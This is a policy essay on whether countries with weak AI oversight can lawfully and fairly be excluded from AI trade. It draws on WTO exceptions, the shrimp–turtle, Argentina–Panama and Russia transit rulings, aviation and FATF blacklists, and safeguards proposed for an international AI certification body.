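China's draft list of controlled technologies does not sort countries into tiers. But a licence requirement lets officials treat countries differently without publishing a list of countries, as US officials did in the Gulf. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

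If China adopts the draft, countries will be less able to rely on Chinese technology to avoid American conditions. A middle-sized country that wanted to run the best closed Chinese models in its own data centres would need Beijing's permission, just as it needs Washington's for certain chips. It could still download any models that Chinese developers had published, so its position would depend largely on whether they kept publishing their best ones.

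## Is it lawful and fair to exclude countries with weak AI oversight?

The United States and China both defend their export controls mainly as security measures. A government that refused AI products because the exporting country regulates badly would need a different justification. Trade law provides one, and its conditions also address some of listed countries' complaints about unfairness.

### Equal treatment and its exceptions

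The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). Both require a member to give equal treatment to like products from all other members. If the EU lets people use a Korean chatbot but bans an equivalent one from another member, that member can complain that the EU has broken this rule.

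A member may break the rule under the general exceptions or the security exceptions. The general exceptions, in Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS, allow measures necessary to protect human life or health. The member must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same conditions, or use safety to disguise a trade restriction. The security exceptions allow action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The GATT text, reproduced in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), limits such action to nuclear materials, supplies for the military, wartime "or other emergency in international relations", and duties under the UN Charter.

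Aviation blacklists have largely avoided these questions because an annex to GATS exempts traffic rights, which are the permissions to fly between countries. No WTO panel has therefore had to decide whether the EU Air Safety List discriminates. AI has no such annex, so copying the aviation model would create problems under trade law. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) draws lessons from transport safety but concludes more generally that AI governance can't simply replicate existing institutions.

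### The case for an AI ban

In an appendix to their IAIO proposal, Trager and colleagues argue that import and export controls on AI are compatible with trade law "prima facie", meaning on their face. They rely on both kinds of exception, and expect the WTO to ask four questions about whether a restriction is necessary:

1. How important is the interest it protects?
2. How much does it contribute to protecting that interest?
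3. How much does it restrict trade?
4. Is a less restrictive alternative reasonably available?

They consider the first easy to answer, given the risks of advanced AI. The answers to the second and fourth depend on how the controls are designed, but they think effective controls based on agreed international standards would probably pass.

That last condition is demanding. Banning apps because their programmers used a coding assistant from X would restrict a lot of trade and add little safety. A ban on open-weight models would be hard to justify under the second question, since copies would stay in circulation. The fourth question makes a ban harder to justify whenever a government could test the model itself. The case for exclusion is strongest for hosted frontier models, because testing can't show whether the provider protects its weights or what it runs internally. For those risks, a foreign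 government may have no practical alternative to judging the home regulator.

Trager and colleagues also say their measures would be legitimate under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which favours rules based on international standards. The IAIO could write those standards. However, the agreement covers only goods, so it would help with chips and robots but not hosted models. The standards body must also be open to all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection scheme as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards from an AI club that chose its own members would probably be rejected for the same reason.

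How trade law would classify AI is also uncertain. Trager and colleagues acknowledge a debate over whether trade law applies to AI at all. A hosted model looks like a service, but nobody has settled whether a downloaded file of weights is a good or a service. Governments are not close to resolving this. They have let even their moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions lapse, and a recent meeting ended without agreement on how to respond, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

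### The shrimp case

The closest precedent for certifying states is the United States' ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in shrimp nets. The United States also required its own boats to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban. Musto and Redgwell note that this was the first WTO claim by a coalition of developing countries against a developed one.

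The WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the United States in October 1998. It accepted the aim of protecting turtles, but objected to how American officials had run the scheme:

- They required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, without asking whether it suited local conditions.
- They gave 14 countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to comply, and everyone else four months. India said at the hearing that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets.
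- They made much greater efforts to transfer the technology to those 14 countries.
- They gave applicants no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. A country learned that it had failed when its name didn't appear on the published list.

The United States kept the ban but revised the scheme's guidelines. According to a later WTO report, the new guidelines let a country qualify with a different programme if it was "comparably effective". In 2001, the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme against a challenge from Malaysia.

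Howse (2002), in *Appellate Body Rulings in the Turtles Case*, draws two conclusions that help the IAIO. A government may make market access depend on the exporting country's policies, and it doesn't need a treaty first. The Appellate Body reasoned that requiring a treaty would give every country in the negotiations a veto.

Howse also argues that a government may judge whole countries instead of individual shipments, but this claim has weaker support. The original American scheme refused shrimp caught with the right device if the country lacked a certificate, and the Appellate Body counted this against the scheme. The revised scheme let such shipments in. A lower panel considered that change essential, but the Appellate Body did not list it as a requirement. Howse's reading is plausible, but the Appellate Body has never upheld a scheme that shuts out companies known to comply, as the broad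 version of the IAIO's import ban would.

An AI ban would also have to pass a stricter test, because it would have to be "necessary" to protect life or health. The United States relied on the exception for conserving natural resources, which only requires a measure to be one "relating to" that goal.

The IAIO would repeat the American mistake if it refused South Korea a certificate only because the country's law requires no licences. South Korea should at least have a chance to show that its system is "comparably effective", which for AI might mean that it makes models as safe as licensing would.

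### Panama and the Argentine list

A dispute about services is a closer parallel to a list of badly regulated countries. Argentina taxed dealings with some countries less favorably because it considered them "non-cooperative" for not sharing tax information. *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS* (Delimatsis and Hoekman, 2018) describes one of the eight measures that Panama challenged. When an Argentine borrower paid interest to a foreign lender, Argentina applied a 35% tax to 43% of the payment if the lender's country was cooperative, and to the whole payment if it wasn't. The tax on $100,000 of interest was therefore either $15,050 or $35,000.

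Argentina lost before the panel because it hadn't followed its own criteria. It had classified several countries as cooperative without getting any tax information from them. It moved Panama to the cooperative group in January 2014, soon after the WTO set up the panel, although the two countries had no agreement to exchange information. The panel concluded that the list distinguished countries by origin.

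The Appellate Body reversed this in 2016, holding that the panel should have considered whether access to tax information made the services different. It didn't decide whether the services were alike, so Argentina avoided a finding against it without proving that its list was fair.

Delimatsis and Hoekman agree with the outcome but not the reasoning. They would have treated the case as one about enforcing domestic law, since Argentina was mainly pursuing its own taxpayers. That limits its value as a precedent for AI, where the target would be a foreign provider. The panel's criticism is still useful, because if a government claimed to rate oversight but gave good ratings to friendly countries that failed the test, those ratings would be evidence against it.

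### Russia and the security exception

WTO members avoided testing the security exception for seven decades. The WTO first ruled on it in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia argued that only it could judge its own security needs, and the United States supported it, arguing that no panel could review such a claim.

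The panel disagreed with both. It held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone don't qualify, as Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine* notes.

A state must then explain its security interests in good faith. The further the situation is from war, the more detailed the explanation must be. The state can't relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests. The measures must also have a plausible connection to the emergency, but the state itself decides whether they are necessary. Russia's explanation was vague, but it won because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict.

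Countries can easily pass this test only in a real emergency. In December 2022, a WTO panel found that relations between the United States and Hong Kong were not bad enough to justify an American rule on how to label Hong Kong goods. Poor AI oversight in a friendly country would be even further from an emergency. A chip ban might instead qualify as a restriction on military supplies. China began a WTO complaint against American chip controls that same month but does not seem to have asked for a panel, so the argument is untested.

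### Is oversight a better ground than nationality?

Outside an emergency, it is lawful and fair to exclude countries with weak AI oversight. The general exceptions prohibit unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same conditions. Two countries with very different AI oversight are arguably not in the same conditions, so a government can use that difference to explain why it treats them differently, but not to explain a ban based on nationality.

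| Reason for the ban | Likely defence | What the government has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The home state oversees AI badly | Exception for life and health | The same criteria for every country, a real gain in safety, and no milder alternative |
| The home state is a rival | Security exception | An emergency or a link to military supplies, and good faith |
| The model failed a safety test | Perhaps none needed | The same test for domestic models |

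The last row relies on Howse's argument that a rule about how a product is made does not discriminate if it applies to domestic products too. Traditional trade lawyers disagree and say such a rule would need an exception.

These distinctions matter less than they used to because the losing government can often avoid a final ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved. The United States has blocked the selection of new members 100 times (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The EU, China, Japan, Britain and others have agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves instead. If X had joined that arrangement, it could get a final ruling against an EU ban, but not against an American one.

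Governments also have much more freedom over what they buy for themselves. The basic WTO agreements largely exempt government purchasing, and China has not joined the separate agreement that covers it. The American order removing DeepSeek from federal agencies is therefore much safer legally than a general ban would be.

### "We did not write this standard"

A lawful ban can still be unfair. The first complaint concerns who makes the rules.

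Most of the 16 states whose airlines the EU bans for weak oversight are African. In 2010 the African Airlines Association said that if anyone published such a blacklist, it should be the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). African states belong to ICAO and the EU applies ICAO's rules, so the association was objecting more to the EU making the judgment than to the standard it used.

Small states have had a stronger complaint about FATF. Its first blacklist, in June 2000, named 15 countries and territories. None was a FATF member, and nine were small islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific. They had to meet standards set by a group of mostly rich countries that they could not join. In 2020 the Caribbean Community, a regional organisation, objected that the European Commission had added the Bahamas, Barbados and Jamaica to its own list without consulting them.

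Participation in AI governance is closer to FATF's in 2000 than to ICAO's. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at which countries had joined seven major governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, or 61% of UN members, had joined none, and most of these were in the global South. The network of national institutes that test models together began in November 2024 with ten members, and Kenya was the only African one.

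The UN has since widened the discussion. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel has 40 experts, with no more than two of the same nationality. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. But the panel's reports may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments to talk. Neither can set a standard that X would have to meet, so the 118 countries can now take part in the discussion but still have no vote on the rules.

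The best reply is that a government has a duty to protect its own people and doesn't need the exporting country's permission to keep out a dangerous medical chatbot. If every exporting country had to agree, those with the weakest oversight could block any standard. This argument justifies a government's own entry rules, but it gives weaker support for calling those rules international or asking third countries to enforce them.

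### "We have no inspectors"

Poor countries also complain that ratings don't distinguish governments that neglect oversight from those that can't afford it. A government may want to oversee AI properly but be unable to match what technology companies pay the few people who can evaluate a model.

A passenger is in as much danger when a regulator can't afford inspectors as when it takes bribes. The people most exposed usually live in the regulator's own country. In Nigeria, crashes of three domestic flights in October 2005, December 2005 and October 2006 killed 321 people. Nigeria passed a new aviation law in 2006 and got the FAA's Category 1 rating in 2010. Outsiders who lower their standards out of sympathy may leave a country's residents with worse protection.

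Still, capacity should affect what others do about a bad rating. The WTO ruled against the United States in the shrimp case partly because it gave some countries time and help that it denied to others. If a small country needs ten evaluators at $150,000 a year each, the total would be $1.5 million a year, a minor expense for the governments behind an IAIO but a serious one for a poor ministry. Funding may not be enough, because the evaluators could leave for better-paid jobs. This is one reason for the IAIO to offer inspections as a service.

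Import bans and export bans also affect countries with little oversight capacity differently. A country with no AI developers loses little when others ban its models, but it could lose a lot if they stopped selling it chips and models, as the IAIO proposal would allow. A hospital in Malawi might then lose a diagnostic tool made and supervised in France because Malawi had no AI regulator, even though using the tool would endanger nobody abroad. An export ban makes sense for large clusters of chips or copies of powerful model weights, but not for ordinary use of a hosted model.

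The import rule could hurt Malawi too, depending on its wording. Trager and colleagues say in one place that a product's supply chain should involve only certified jurisdictions, and in another that the AI in it should have been trained in one. The first version would block a Malawian company from exporting an app built on a certified French model, while the second would allow it. The second is fairer and almost as safe.

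### "Our companies did nothing wrong"

Country-wide bans and grey lists hurt well-run companies and ordinary residents, who can't hire inspectors or pass a law themselves.

Supporters can reply that a good company benefits from its country's certificate and should expect to suffer when the certificate loses its value. They can also say that an airline or AI developer that loses foreign customers has a strong reason to press its government for a better regulator, and that the government may listen to it more than to a foreign auditor.

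That reply works better in aviation than in AI. X's largest developer may prefer weak oversight and have the most influence over the government, while the companies that want a better regulator are too small to sway it. The ban would then punish the small companies without creating effective pressure for reform.

Exemptions for individual companies reduce the unfairness. The EU has let two Angolan airlines fly, and the United States admitted shrimp from boats that used the right device. An AI developer in X could similarly submit to inspection by another country's regulator or by the IAIO. This would reduce the pressure on X's government to reform, since its best companies would have less reason to complain, but that seems acceptable. Exemptions would also make the scheme much easier to defend at the WTO.

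A ban also protects the country imposing it more than the people of the country it targets. An airline banned from flying to Brussels can still fly at home, and a chatbot banned abroad can still give dangerous advice to users in its home country. The harm that weak oversight does to residents is therefore a reason to help the targeted country fix its regulator, and it justifies a ban only if the ban makes that country's government act.

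### "Powerful countries never get listed"

FATF has never grey-listed a G7 country. The United States wrote the Diffusion Rule's tiers and exempted itself from them. The shrimp case had a similar flaw. The Appellate Body noted that the United States was enforcing turtle protection on other countries without having ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity. Argentina was itself under FATF monitoring when Panama filed its complaint against it.

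One answer is that uneven enforcement is better than none. If inspectors ban 20 unsafe airlines but don't dare to ban a 21st, passengers are still safer than if all 21 could fly. A small country with a bad regulator can't demand a good rating just because a big country with a bad regulator got one.

This answer is less convincing for AI, because a list that left out the United States and China would miss most of the danger while burdening countries that contribute little to it. Leaving out those two might also undermine the claim that the list is about safety.

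Trade law offers a partial remedy by requiring governments to be even-handed. The conservation exception allows a trade restriction only if the government also restricts its own producers, and the general exceptions prohibit disguised protectionism. The United States has no general AI law, so it would struggle to defend a ban on countries for lacking one. The EU would have a stronger case, at least once it has enforced the AI Act for a few years.

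Large countries are also easier to challenge over one product than over their whole system, as regulators showed when they grounded the 737 MAX. An oversight body could assess every country by the same standard, publish the results, and leave governments to act on individual AI models. The United States or China might never face a blanket ban, but buyers would know which regulators had failed the assessment.

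### "This is about business, or politics"

The African Airlines Association also argued in 2010 that the EU list mainly benefited European airlines, which dominated flights to Africa. European carriers surely gained passengers, but that doesn't prove that the Commission acted to help them, and the safety problems it cited were often real. Still, the suspicion is hard to disprove when the same authority looks after both safety and the local industry.

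Chip policy offers better evidence of mixed motives. The Diffusion Rule put EU members in two different tiers even though they share the AI Act, and two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. More recently, the Trump administration significantly relaxed controls on AI exports to the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear what the United States got in return, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). When access can change that much without any visible change in oversight, other countries will reasonably suspect that a bad AI rating is a negotiating tactic.

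A rating can be right even if the people who issued it had selfish reasons, so it is more useful to ask what the excluded country would have to do to regain access. The rating is probably about oversight if the country could return by hiring evaluators and investigating accidents, but not if it would have to buy more American chips, sell a company or change its foreign policy. Publishing the criteria and the evidence lets outsiders check whether the rating is about oversight.

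### Safeguards for listed countries

Existing systems offer several ways to make a list fairer, though none uses all of them.

| Safeguard | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice, reasons and a hearing | The EU lets airlines comment before it bans them | Takes time, which matters in an emergency |
| Independent appeal | EU courts can review the Air Safety List | FATF and ICAO ratings have no equivalent |
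| Help with correcting faults | ICAO's experts in Kyrgyzstan | Trained staff may leave |
| Graded restrictions | The FAA freezes new service but allows existing flights | Leaves some of the danger in place |
| A vote on the standard | ICAO members elect the council that adopts its standards | Slows decisions |
| Easier treatment for the poorest | FATF's changes of October 2024 | Real risks may go unlisted |

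Notice, reasons and a hearing should come first because they are easy to provide and the shrimp ruling comes close to requiring them. The EU's original procedure gave an airline ten working days to comment in writing and let it request an oral hearing. An AI regulator could use a similar procedure, and in an emergency it could restrict a model immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

Appeals are harder to arrange for an international list. Delimatsis and Hoekman point out that FATF has no legal personality, so a country that disputes its listing has no obvious way to sue. It can only try to persuade the members that listed it. An IAIO could have an appeals panel from the start, whose members hadn't taken part in the original audit. The panel would need to see the evidence, including commercial secrets, which some governments would be reluctant to share.

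Restrictions should also match the fault. If X's regulator can't check whether developers protect their model weights, other countries have reason to refuse to send the weights of powerful models to X, but little reason to ban a farming app made there. Matching restrictions to faults limits the harm to innocent companies and makes it easier to argue that no milder measure would work.

Voting rights are the most contentious safeguard. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted votes, permanent board seats and decisions by consensus, which in practice favour powerful states. They also describe the Forest Stewardship Council, a timber certification body that gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power so that companies can't outvote everyone else. An AI body could similarly require each standard to win a majority among states with frontier developers and a majority among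 states without them. Each group could then block a standard that served only the other, though the body would probably agree on fewer standards.

FATF's recent changes show that pressure from smaller countries can work. In October 2024 it raised the threshold for reviewing the poorest countries and gave them up to two years to improve before they could be listed. FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in its current round. In 2025 it also began inviting a few non-members to its meetings as guests for a year, starting with the Cayman Islands and Senegal. Guests can speak but can't block a decision, so most of the people who vote on a small state's listing still come from larger states.
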